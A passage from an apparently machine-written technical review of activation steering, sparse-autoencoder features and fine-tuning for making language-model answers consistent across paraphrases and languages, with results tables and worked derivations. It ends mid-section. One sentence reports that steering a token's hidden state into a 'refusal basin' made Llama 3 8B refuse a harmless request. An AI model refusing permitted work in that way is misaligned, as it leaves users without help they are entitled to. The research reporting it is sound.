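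LF-Steering uses a TopK SAE, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b.

In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state h has 4,096 entries. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from h and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which gives 65,536 scores, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 192 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results and b to get ĥ. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. In the two-entry example, with b = 0 and the same directions in the encoder and decoder, the scores are 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0, and keeping only the highest gives back the original activation exactly.

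No one specifies in advance which features the SAE learns. Yang and colleagues trained it on general text instead of their task data so that the features would also be useful for other tasks.

### Finding features and boosting them

To choose a layer, they applied the probing procedure from the head edit to each layer's whole hidden state and took the layer with the most accurate probe. Accuracy was highest between layers 17 and 32. It was still around 65% in the early layers, although these mostly capture the literal text. Some instructions probably cause more clashes than others, so a probe can beat chance from the wording alone.

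They then collected 500 pairs of prompts in which the model answers u correctly and its paraphrase v wrongly. For each feature, they computed the average difference at the last token:

g = (1/500) Σ |z(u) − z(v)|.

Features with g above 0.1 count as key features. If a key feature is active on a new prompt, its value z increases to z + αg, with α = 20. Inactive features stay at zero. The change therefore varies between prompts, whereas the head edit always adds the same vector.

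The absolute value in the formula removes the sign of the difference. A feature that averages 0.3 on the successful prompts and 0.1 on the failing ones can have g = 0.2, and so can a feature with the opposite pattern. Steering adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 to both whenever they are active, although the second feature is associated with wrong answers and would ideally be weakened. A feature that rises in half of the pairs and falls in the other half can also have a high g, even if it is unrelated to correctness.

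Swapping u and v leaves g unchanged, so the boost contains no information about which prompt got the right answer. On a yes/no task, one of two different answers is always right, and the 500 pairs are only pairs whose answers differ. In the classification tasks, LF-Steering therefore uses no more information about correct answers than the head edit does.

The boost could still make answers agree. Suppose a feature has the value 0.3 under one wording and 0.1 under another. After a boost of 4, the values are 4.3 and 4.1. Llama 2 rescales the hidden state before each later component uses it, so a large shared addition makes the remaining difference between the wordings relatively small. But this works only if the feature is active under both wordings. If the lower value just misses the top 192, the SAE sets it to zero and it gets no boost. The values are then 4.3 and 0, so the boost has increased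 the difference.

How often this happens depends on the feature. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* and measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare features, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of features kept rose from 32 to 128. Common features nearly always stayed active. LF-Steering keeps 192 features, though from a larger set and in a different model. The features that matter most for a task may well be active on almost all of its prompts, which would make them safer to boost.

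Taking the sign into account would be easy. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, select features that change by a large amount and in the same direction when someone adds context to a prompt, reformats it or edits it slightly. On new variants of the prompts, these features moved in the expected direction 87.6% of the time in Gemma 3 4B and 87.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 81.6% and 79.4% for features selected by the size of the change alone. Selecting by size alone therefore finds mostly features with a fairly stable direction, which suggests that ignoring the sign harms LF-Steering less when it selects features than when it boosts them all.

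### Results on the five datasets

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the same consistency scores as before in brackets (lower is better for the first three datasets, higher for the two PopQA datasets). The neuron-level version applies the same method to the 4,096 entries of the hidden state, without an SAE.

| Method | RobustBOOLQ | RobustSST2 | RobustMRPC | PopQA sport | PopQA capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
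| Unedited | 46.40 (10.55) | 85.66 (4.88) | 67.15 (5.36) | 50.83 (0.79) | 73.33 (0.73) |
| ActAdd | 55.70 (11.63) | 89.44 (4.51) | 49.50 (17.44) | 57.31 (0.79) | 73.83 (0.79) |
| CAA | 53.90 (9.58) | 86.46 (4.71) | 68.38 (4.77) | 53.78 (0.79) | 75.03 (0.81) |
| Head edit | 57.50 (5.10) | 89.90 (4.54) | 68.62 (4.47) | 53.20 (0.80) | 74.36 (0.77) |
| LF-Steering, neuron level | 50.50 (9.07) | 86.35 (4.78) | 68.13 (4.91) | 52.74 (0.79) | 74.36 (0.76) |
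| LF-Steering | 66.40 (3.39) | 90.13 (3.14) | 68.38 (4.41) | 64.43 (0.78) | 75.19 (0.83) |

LF-Steering has the highest accuracy on four datasets, but only two of the leads are large. It answered 89 more of the 1,000 yes/no questions correctly than the head edit, and 430 more of the 3,829 sport prompts. On film reviews it got two more right out of 872, and on capitals it beat CAA by seven answers out of 4,515. On RobustMRPC it got one fewer right than the head edit, and like CAA it probably did no better than always answering "yes".

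Yang and colleagues report an average consistency gain of 4.5 points on the two PopQA datasets, but all of it comes from the capitals dataset. On the sport dataset, accuracy oddly rose by 13.6 points while similarity fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.78. Steering may have made the sport answers longer, which could raise accuracy under lenient grading while making the answers less similar. Comparing answer lengths before and after steering would test this.

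The neuron-level comparison is the most direct evidence that the SAE helps. Steering features instead of neurons improved every accuracy score, by 15.9 points on yes/no questions and 11.7 on sport, but by less than 1 on RobustMRPC and capitals. However, LF-Steering's absolute differences may not suit neurons, which can be positive or negative, while SAE features that survive the TopK step are nearly always positive. If a neuron averages −0.5 on successful prompts and −0.2 on failing ones, a steering vector should lower it by some multiple of 0.3, but an absolute difference would raise it. CAA uses signed differences at the same layer, so it is a fairer comparison. LF-Steering still beat it by 12.5 points on yes/no questions and 10.7 on sport.

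Two further tests on RobustBOOLQ replaced either the located layer or the located features with random ones. A random layer gave 58.40% accuracy with a spread of 8.01 points, and random features gave 51.10% with a spread of 16.59. Both accuracies are higher than the unedited model's 46.40%, though the paper presents them as declines because they are lower than the full method's. Steering at a random layer gave 12 of the 20 points that the full method gained, and slightly higher accuracy than the located head edit, so a good part of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on finding the best layer. Random features added almost 5 points but made the model much more sensitive to wording, so choosing the right features matters for consistency on this dataset.

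Part of the gain could come from the SAE itself. The paper gives formulas for the new feature values but doesn't specify how they are fed back into the model. If the model continues with the decoded ĥ, it loses any information the 192 features don't capture, which can change its behaviour even without a boost. A run with α = 0 would measure this effect.

LF-Steering did little harm on unrelated tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.00 to 70.60% on news classification and from 88.60 to 89.60% on other film reviews, which is three and five more correct answers out of 500. One summarization score fell by 0.36 points and another rose by 0.62. ActAdd had a lower accuracy on news classification, at 67.20%. A feature relevant to one task will often be inactive on another, and then LF-Steering changes nothing. This is an advantage over a constant vector, but these tests are too small to show how large it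 is.

### Setting the results beside fine-tuning

The LF-Steering paper has no fine-tuning baseline. The only available comparison is with the results Yang and colleagues reported in the head-editing study, which used the same model and datasets.

| Dataset | Head edit, accuracy against fine-tuning | LF-Steering, accuracy against fine-tuning | LF-Steering, consistency | Fine-tuning, consistency |
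|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | −24.30 | −15.40 | 3.39 | 3.87 |
| RobustSST2 | −1.49 | −1.26 | 3.14 | 1.94 |
| RobustMRPC | −11.52 | −11.76 | 4.41 | 2.40 |
| PopQA sport | −20.83 | −9.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| PopQA capital | +3.47 | +4.30 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning is still more accurate on four datasets. LF-Steering narrows the gap by about nine points on yes/no questions and eleven on sport, but it barely narrows it on film reviews and doesn't narrow it on RobustMRPC. Fine-tuning is also more consistent on every dataset except yes/no questions, where LF-Steering has a slightly smaller spread.

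That exception is too small to be meaningful. By the same calculation as for the head edit, chance alone would produce a spread of about 3.7 points at 66% accuracy and 3.0 points at 82%. A standard deviation from six values is also uncertain by roughly a third, much more than the difference between 3.39 and 3.87.

The comparison is also uncertain because nobody ran the two methods side by side. The fine-tuning recipe is largely unknown, and a better or worse one could change the gaps. Yang and colleagues also tried different values of the threshold and of α on RobustBOOLQ, and adopted the threshold at which accuracy there peaked. If they used the test questions for this, the result on that dataset is somewhat inflated. That probably doesn't explain most of the 20-point gain, since every strength they tried from 5 to 50 improved on the unedited model. They also don't mention a separate search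 for the sport questions, where the gain was large too.

The SAE also weakens the main argument for steering, which is that it needs little compute. Yang and colleagues first had to train an SAE on 850,000 texts, using eight GPUs for 32,000 steps. They don't report how long this took, but the five fine-tuning runs in the earlier study took 10.3 GPU hours in total, and training the SAE would have taken less only if each step lasted under 0.15 seconds. The SAE's two matrices hold about 537 million numbers, so each step is a sizeable calculation, and LF-Steering probably used more compute than fine-tuning the model for all five tasks.

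The SAE has to be trained only once if later tasks can use it too. However, it only works for the layer it was trained on, and the best layer may differ between tasks. Its encoder also performs about 268 million multiplications for every hidden state it processes, roughly 4% of what the model itself needs for a token, whereas the head edit adds practically no computation.

### What the labelled features suggest

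To see what the method was strengthening, Yang and colleagues picked one of the top-ranked features for each of two datasets and labeled it based on the text that activated it. They describe the RobustBOOLQ feature as "looking for answer" and the one from the capitals dataset as location-related questions.

Neither feature could indicate which answer is right. The location feature is active on questions about both Ireland and North Carolina, so strengthening it can't favour Dublin over Raleigh. Strengthening it could make the model more likely to reply with a plain place name, however the question is worded. That would fit the results on capitals, where similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.83 but accuracy rose by less than two points.

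The feature from RobustBOOLQ may have more to do with understanding the instruction. One of the printed examples ends "passage answers the question? Respond with 'yes' or 'no'". A literal reading makes this a question about whether the passage contains an answer, not what the answer is. A model could sensibly reply "yes" to nearly every such prompt and be marked wrong whenever the correct answer to the underlying question is "no". Some of GPT-4's 30 rewordings may therefore have changed the task, which would help explain the unedited model's strangely low score.

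Strengthening the "looking for answer" feature might push the model towards answering the question itself. If so, LF-Steering mostly corrects a misunderstanding of the task, which is useful but may not help with prompts the model already understands. The steered model scores 66.40%, only about four points above the 62% from always giving the more common answer. Counting "yes", "no" and unusable replies before and after steering would show how much of the gain comes from correcting this misunderstanding.

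Labels based on the texts that most activate a feature are weak evidence of what steering it will do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in this way. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer on 87.5% of the prompts about its identity. When they strengthened the feature moderately, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. So strengthening a feature that is active during a behaviour does not always produce more of that behaviour.

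*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a related distinction between features that track the input and features that affect the output. The input-tracking features steered poorly even when they looked relevant. Both labels in LF-Steering describe the input. In a general benchmark, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that better labels can help, though prompting still worked better.

A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt's wording. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features for particular names in a task where the model has to choose the right name. Rewording the prompt made the features only 10 to 20% less active, but removing one then lowered the score of its name by 0.42 instead of 0.89. Boosting a feature by the same amount may therefore have twice the effect under one wording as under another, even if the feature is active under both.

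### Later work with signed features

In the closest later work, *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, Cho and Hockenmaier (2025) avoided the lost sign, and they used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models instead of training their own. They compared an ordinary prompt with a version that repeats the test question, which tends to improve answers. For each feature, they counted how often it was stronger in the better prompt and how often it was weaker. To get the steering vector, they added the directions of up to five features that were usually stronger and subtracted those of up to five that were usually weaker.

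The test used four classification tasks, each with 15 prompts that varied the worked examples or their order. The vector was added only at the label words in those examples, such as "positive" or "negative". The score is the mean of accuracy and F1, which also accounts for how well a model does on each label.

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
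| Gemma 2 9B | 76.54 | 80.00 | 1.87 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.49 | 73.33 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.98 | 77.19 | 2.36 | 1.44 |

The spread fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. Weak prompts often gained the most. With Llama 3 on news classification, for example, the five worst prompts improved by 6.4 points and the five best by 3.5. Adding the same vector at every token gave smaller gains, so the choice of both position and features contributed to the improvement.

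These results make it more plausible that SAE features can reduce a model's sensitivity to its prompt, and they cover newer models than Llama 2. But they concern the choice and order of examples, not paraphrased instructions, and Cho and Hockenmaier didn't compare their method with fine-tuning either. They also found that repeating the question strengthened some features in nearly every case. SAE features evidently respond to a prompt's form even when its meaning stays the same, so a feature that differs between two paraphrases may reflect only how they are written.

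Research on SAE steering has since moved towards choosing the size and sign of each feature's change together. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) calculates both from how often each feature is active in a target set of texts, and limits changes that would take the model too far from a reference set. Morise aimed to control what kind of question Llama 3.1 8B asks about a topic, not to make its answers consistent, and trained a new SAE for this purpose with 65,536 features on 77 million activations.

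## Why paraphrases diverge inside a model, and what an added vector can change

The head edit and LF-Steering can make a model's answers agree more often, but neither explains why two wordings of one question get different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation that relates the difference in output to the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. Their formula also shows why adding the same vector to every prompt can improve consistency only to a limited extent.

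### How far apart two outputs can be

Let h₀ and h₁ be the last-token hidden states of two paraphrases at the same layer. Let L(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to one particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option. If h₁ is close to h₀, then

L(h₁) − L(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g is the gradient of L at h₀, a vector that gives how fast L changes with each entry of the hidden state. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats L as a straight line between the two points and ignores any curvature. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so to first order

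|L(h₁) − L(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Suppose g is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the two states differ by (2, 0). The bound is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The actual change is 0.6, which makes the token 1.8 times as probable. If the states differ by (1.6, −1.2) instead, the distance is still 2 and the bound is still 1, but the change is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, because only the part of the difference that lies along the gradient has any effect. A small bound therefore guarantees similar outputs, but outputs can also be similar when the bound is large.

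Liu and Chu measured both factors at every layer of eleven small models (up to 4 billion parameters) from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets (ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and with 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC Challenge, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to compensate, and the bound tended to rise through the layers in all the models.

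### What the growing distance means

Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier that they trained on ten classes of small pictures. ResNet moved pictures of the same class closer together over its first three stages. They conclude that language models disperse prompts of the same meaning instead of clustering them, and that this makes it hard for the models to treat such prompts alike.

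The two measurements aren't comparable, though. For ResNet, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them and can't exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and hidden states get longer as they pass through a model. Two states with a cosine of 0.9 are 4.5 apart if both have length 10, and 45 apart if both have length 100.

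Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found this pattern with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The last-token states of different prompts got longer and moved further apart with depth, while their average cosine similarity hardly changed. These prompts were unrelated texts, so we don't know if the same holds for paraphrases. Repeating Liu and Chu's measurement with vectors scaled to length 1 would show whether it does.

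The length of the vectors also affects the gradient. Because the model rescales hidden states, a step of a given size has less effect on a long vector than on a short one. If the vectors got longer and nothing else changed, the distance would rise, the gradient would fall by a similar factor, and the bound would stay roughly the same. In some of the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance drops abruptly at certain layers while the gradient jumps, as expected if the vectors got shorter. The bound is therefore more informative than the distance alone.

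Part of the rise in the bound probably comes from how information reaches the last token. Several of the templates end in "Answer:", so their last tokens start with nearly the same vector, and differences in wording reach them only as attention heads bring them in from earlier tokens. The rise doesn't show that the model becomes more sensitive with depth, because the difference in output for a given pair of prompts is the same whichever layer is used to bound it.

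One token's probability can also change without the answer changing. Some of the 12 templates end in "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. Without that cue, a model may start its reply with a word such as "The", so the correct letter is less probable as the next token even if the model goes on to choose it. Liu and Chu found that the template explained more of the variation in the models' raw token scores than the question did, except in GPT-2 small and medium. A template that raises the scores of all the options equally would contribute to this result without changing any answer.

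For consistency, it matters more whether a wording helps some questions and hurts others. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured this interaction between wording and question in four models. It accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples on average, and for more than 70% on two of the tasks. So there is usually no single best wording for a developer to adopt.

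Liu and Chu compared their bound with the share of wording pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher share of these pairs. This gives the theory some support, but each series has only two or three models.

They also tested which changes to a prompt move the hidden state furthest. In most cases typing errors had the largest effect, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation or capitals, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. A typing error often splits a word into different tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, saw a similar effect in models that write code. In 6.09% of cases, changing only a program's spacing or naming style changed whether the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was correct. They traced the problem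 to the earliest layers, where the tokens do not line up with the units of the programming language.

### Forcing two hidden states to be equal

Liu and Chu tested whether the distance between hidden states causes the difference in output by setting that distance to zero. They ran the model on two paraphrases, A and B, replaced A's hidden state at one layer with B's, and let the model finish processing A. They then compared the output with B's normal output. The table shows the results for Qwen1.5 4B on ARC Challenge. The last column converts the average difference in log probability into a ratio between the two probabilities.

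| Where the state was replaced | Difference in log probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The replacement reduced the difference at all three depths in all eleven models, and always by more at deeper layers.

According to the formula, a distance of zero should give a difference of zero. Some difference remains because Liu and Chu evidently replaced only the last token's state. If they had replaced the states of all the tokens, the later layers would have had identical inputs and produced identical outputs. Instead, attention heads in the later layers still attend to the earlier tokens of prompt A and carry information about its wording back to the last position. Three quarters of the layers can do this if the replacement happens a quarter of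 the way through the model, but only the last quarter can if it happens three quarters of the way through. A complete first-order formula would need a term for every token in the prompt, not just the last.

The output depends only on the last token's final state, so replacing that state would remove the whole difference in output between any two prompts. The stronger effect at deeper layers is therefore largely a consequence of how transformers work, and it would probably appear even with unrelated prompts.

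The experiment shows that the last token's state carries much of the effect of the wording. It is weaker evidence that distance itself matters, because the replacement also copies whatever B's state contains about the answer. One could test whether distance matters by removing only the part of the difference between the states that lies along the gradient. If the first-order account is right, removing that part should work almost as well as replacing the whole state, even though it would barely change the distance.

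The replacement is a causal test, not a practical remedy, because it needs both prompts. Running B to get its hidden state already gives B's answer. The replacement also pulls A's answer towards B's, whichever is right.

### What a constant vector leaves unchanged

Liu and Chu don't discuss steering with a fixed vector, but their formula extends to it easily. If one adds αv to the hidden states of both paraphrases, the difference between them becomes

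(h₁ + αv) − (h₀ + αv) = h₁ − h₀.

The added vector cancels out. At the layer where one adds it, the paraphrases stay exactly as far apart as before, whatever the vector and however large α is. This applies to contrastive activation addition, and also to the output of each attention head in the first layer that the head edit changes. (LF-Steering is different, because its boost depends on which features are active.)

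*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the smallest change that gives one group of activations the same average as another is to add the difference between the two averages. This result gives steering vectors a theoretical justification. But adding the same vector to every activation does not change how they are spread around their average, and differences between paraphrases are part of that spread.

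A constant vector can still make two answers agree if it puts both on the same side of the decision threshold. For a yes/no question, let the margin be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so that the model answers "yes" when the margin is positive. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the margin is +0.3 under one wording and −0.2 under the other, so the model's answers differ. A steering vector that adds 0.5 to every margin changes them to +0.8 and +0.3, which makes both answers correct but leaves the gap between the margins at 0.5.

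The same vector also shifts the margins on questions the model already answers correctly. Suppose the correct answer to another question is "no" and the margins for its two paraphrases are −0.4 and −0.9. Adding the vector changes them to +0.1 and −0.4. The first answer is now wrong, and the two answers no longer agree.

In this simplified picture, adding 0.5 to every margin is equivalent to lowering the threshold for "yes" from 0 to −0.5. Consistency improves if fewer pairs of margins straddle the new threshold than the old one. Accuracy improves if the model answered "no" too often before. If the added number is large enough, every answer becomes "yes" and the model is perfectly consistent, like Elazar and colleagues' baseline.

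A constant vector is therefore best suited to correcting a general bias. This fits the head edit's results on Llama 2, where the only clear gain in consistency was on the yes/no questions. The unedited model's strangely low score on those questions may well have come from a strong bias towards one reply. Questions about capitals or sports have no shared threshold like the one between yes and no, because the right answer is different each time. A constant vector could still help with them by changing the format of the answers or how the model reads the question.

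### Where the first-order argument fails

The example assumes that the vector shifts every margin by the same amount. To first order, the shift is α g(h)·v, where g(h) is now the gradient of the margin at the hidden state h. If everything after the steered layer were linear, this gradient would be the same for all prompts. But as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the path from a hidden state to the output runs through attention, feed-forward networks and normalisation, which are all nonlinear. With different gradients g₀ and g₁ for the two paraphrases, the gap between their margins changes by approximately

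α (g₁ − g₀) · v.

A constant vector can thus narrow or widen the gap in the output, even though it doesn't change the gap at the layer where it is added. For example, if the vector raises the margin of +0.3 to +0.8 and lowers the margin of −0.2 to −0.3, the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.1.

The shifts vary a great deal between prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviours and attitudes. The vectors shifted the margin in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which introduced the term "anti-steerable" for such cases,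 attributes much of the variation to biases in how the model treats the answer options. These figures compare different questions, and the shifts are probably more similar for two paraphrases of one question.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) examines how well the individual examples agree with their average. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the mean. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, where the mean therefore represented few of the examples well. Braun also tried seven ways of prompting the model to obtain the vector. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, but none made steering clearly more reliable. This suggests that, for some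 behaviours, no single direction can steer the model reliably.

Nonlinearity can also help a constant vector work. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved a hidden state gradually in some direction and measured how much the output of later layers changed. Around each natural state they found a region, or basin, in which later layers compress small differences. Two unrelated natural states were usually separated by a barrier, where the layers stretch differences instead. For example, Llama 3 8B has one basin for refusing a request and another for complying, and pushing a single token's state into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

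If paraphrases behave in the same way, two wordings would tend to lead to the same answer when they fall in one basin and to different answers when a barrier separates them. Adding the same vector to both wouldn't change the difference between them, but it could push both into one basin, where later layers would shrink that difference. This is only a possibility, because Finlayson and colleagues didn't test paraphrases. They did find that the right strength depends on the input. When they steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each input produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength.

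The constant vectors that LoFiT trains are another reason not to take the linear picture too literally. They also cancel out at the first layer where they are added, yet they roughly matched a LoRA adapter's accuracy, so training can evidently find vectors that have useful effects in the later layers.

### Interventions that can shrink the difference

An intervention can reduce the distance between two paraphrases at the layer where it is applied only if it treats different hidden states differently. The table shows how the difference Δ = h₁ − h₀ changes. In the table, u and d are unit vectors, c is a vector and k a number that training determines, and x is the input to a weight matrix W.

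| Intervention | New value | New difference |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | h + αv | Δ |
| Projecting out a direction | h − (u·h)u | Δ − (u·Δ)u |
| Capping | h with its component along u limited to a maximum | Smaller or unchanged |
| Input-dependent steering | h + (c·h + k)d | Δ + (c·Δ)d |
| LoRA adapter | (W + BA)x | (W + BA)Δx instead of WΔx |

Projection sets the component along u to zero for every prompt. If two paraphrases differ by (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the difference becomes (0, 4) and the distance falls from 5 to 4. This is useful if much of the effect of wording lies along a few known directions. But the same directions may also carry content, which projection would also remove. For example, Singh and colleagues point out that a model that has lost information about which text is toxic may also be less able to avoid writing it.

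Singh and colleagues also derive a method that matches the spread of two groups of activations as well as their averages. In one dimension, it multiplies every deviation from the average by σ′/σ, the ratio of the target group's standard deviation to the original group's. If the target group has half the original group's spread, two paraphrases end up half as far apart. They developed the method to reduce bias and toxicity, but a developer could in principle choose a target group with little variation between wordings.

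Capping is gentler than projection because it changes only states whose component exceeds the limit. With a limit of 2, components of 5 and 3 both become 2, which removes the difference between them, while components of 1 and 2 stay the same. Researchers have used capping to keep a chatbot's character stable, where the aim is to prevent extremes rather than remove a direction entirely.

Input-dependent steering is the most flexible of these interventions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) fixes the direction d but varies the strength, c·h + k, with the current hidden state h. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary steering, and setting c = −d and k = 0 gives exactly projection. Other values of c can increase the difference between paraphrases, so the result depends on the training objective. Hsu and colleagues trained c and k to reproduce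 example completions, not to make paraphrases agree.

Their method outperformed fixed-strength steering in nearly every combination of eleven tasks and four models, and it matched or outperformed LoRA. However, they used only ten example completions per task and restricted LoRA to rank 1, so we can infer little from this comparison about fine-tuning with more data. Another adaptive method, which raises or lowers a fixed strength for each input, did no better than ordinary steering.

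Fine-tuning can change both factors in Liu and Chu's bound by moving the hidden states of paraphrases closer together and making later layers less sensitive to the differences that remain. As the LoRA row of the table shows, the correction BA multiplies the input, so it acts on the difference between two inputs, whereas an added constant does not. This is a reason to expect more consistency from fine-tuning than from a constant vector, apart from any benefit of training on correct answers.

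But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily use this freedom. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trainable parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings of the same example would move the value in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their total magnitude. To reduce this, Sadrieh adapts a technique for merging models and averages only the gradients whose sign matches the majority. If three wordings give +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the ordinary average is +0.1, but the average of the two positive values is +0.3.

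In models with all weights trained, this nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Training on many wordings without it improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. Adding a penalty for differing outputs, or one designed to align the hidden states, did not reliably reduce it either. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) instead trained the model on artificial shifts of its internal vectors that stand in for difficult paraphrases. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the model's win rate on the worst wording of each prompt by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

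## Making answers agree across languages: prompting, steering and adapters compared

Fine-tuning beat the head edit on Llama 2 partly because it learned from correct answers, which the edit never used. Manev's work on agreement between languages removes most of that advantage by making a steering vector and a trained adapter from the same examples, both for Gemma 3 12B. It compares them with an instruction that tells the model whose point of view to take. All three did about equally well on questions like those in the examples. But steering disturbed more of the model's other answers, and only the instruction had much effect on a new kind of question.

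### How far apart the languages are

The facts come from KLAR, a multilingual collection of entries that each have a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku). Manev kept seven relations, checked the facts against Wikidata and deliberately included disputed cases. Each query used one of five wordings, chosen at random, and GPT-5.1 put the answers into a standard English form so they could be counted across languages.

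Averaged over four models and all pairs of languages, the Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.41 for occupations, 0.40 for cities of origin and 0.36 for religions, but only 0.13 for capitals. Some of the distance for occupations may come only from the choice of label, such as "singer" or "musician".

The instructions also required exactly one answer, even if several were correct. This makes answers easy to count, but it forces a choice that a user might not want. Without that rule, a model could say in any language that Boris Spassky was born in the Soviet Union and later became a French citizen.

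### One set of examples, two methods

The aim was to make Gemma answer an English question as it would answer the same question in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was a persona prompt, which tells the model to take the perspective of a typical person who grew up and lives in, say, Germany, and to rely on what that person would consider natural and correct.

The other methods need contrast pairs. For a subject whose answers differ between languages, Manev paired an answer from the target language with one from English. If Spanish prompts favour France for Spassky and English prompts favour Russia, France is the positive answer and Russia the negative one. There were three versions of the pairs:

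- v0 uses only answers that occur in one of the two languages but not in the other.
- v1 combines every English answer with every target answer, except where the two are identical.
- v2 keeps the identical pairs as well.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) turns these pairs into a vector by averaging the differences between their activations. Manev tried it at all 48 layers with 15 strengths, or 720 settings for each language and version, and used a separate set of subjects to choose the best.

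The adapter learned from the same pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model only the desired answer y⁺ to a prompt x and minimises −log π(y⁺|x), where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. DPO also uses a rejected answer y⁻, and measures both against the original model π₀. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, write out a two-language version of the DPO loss. For a single pair it comes to

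loss = −log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)].

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A smaller β lets the model move further from its original state before the loss levels off. When training starts, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one.

But DPO rewards only the difference between the two answers. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 40% to 30% and the rejected one from 50% to 10%, so other answers rise from 10% to 60%. The DPO loss is then 0.24, almost as good as before, whereas SFT would penalise the fall in the preferred answer.

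SFT and DPO can give quite different results. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used each method to train five models on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Both methods used the correct answers, and DPO also used random wrong answers as the rejected ones. They then measured how similarly a model ranks the answer options in different languages. On Gemma 3 12B, SFT raised this score by 0.6 points and DPO by 6.5, and DPO did better on four of the five models. So we can't assume that an SFT adapter would have done as well as Manev's DPO adapter.

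Neither CAA nor DPO uses the frequency of each answer directly, although the goal is to match a distribution. If Russia and France both occur in both languages but in different proportions, v0 drops the subject. If every sampled answer counts as a candidate, v1 includes the pair in both directions, and the two directions roughly cancel when CAA averages them. Manev suggests that the identical pairs in v2 sent contradictory signals to DPO, but if the two texts in a pair are the same, m is always 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair.

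### Results on the disputed facts

The table shows the average distance between Gemma's answers to English prompts and its answers in the target language, so lower is better. The last column is for a second adapter, trained with the same DPO settings but on questions about everyday customs instead of facts.

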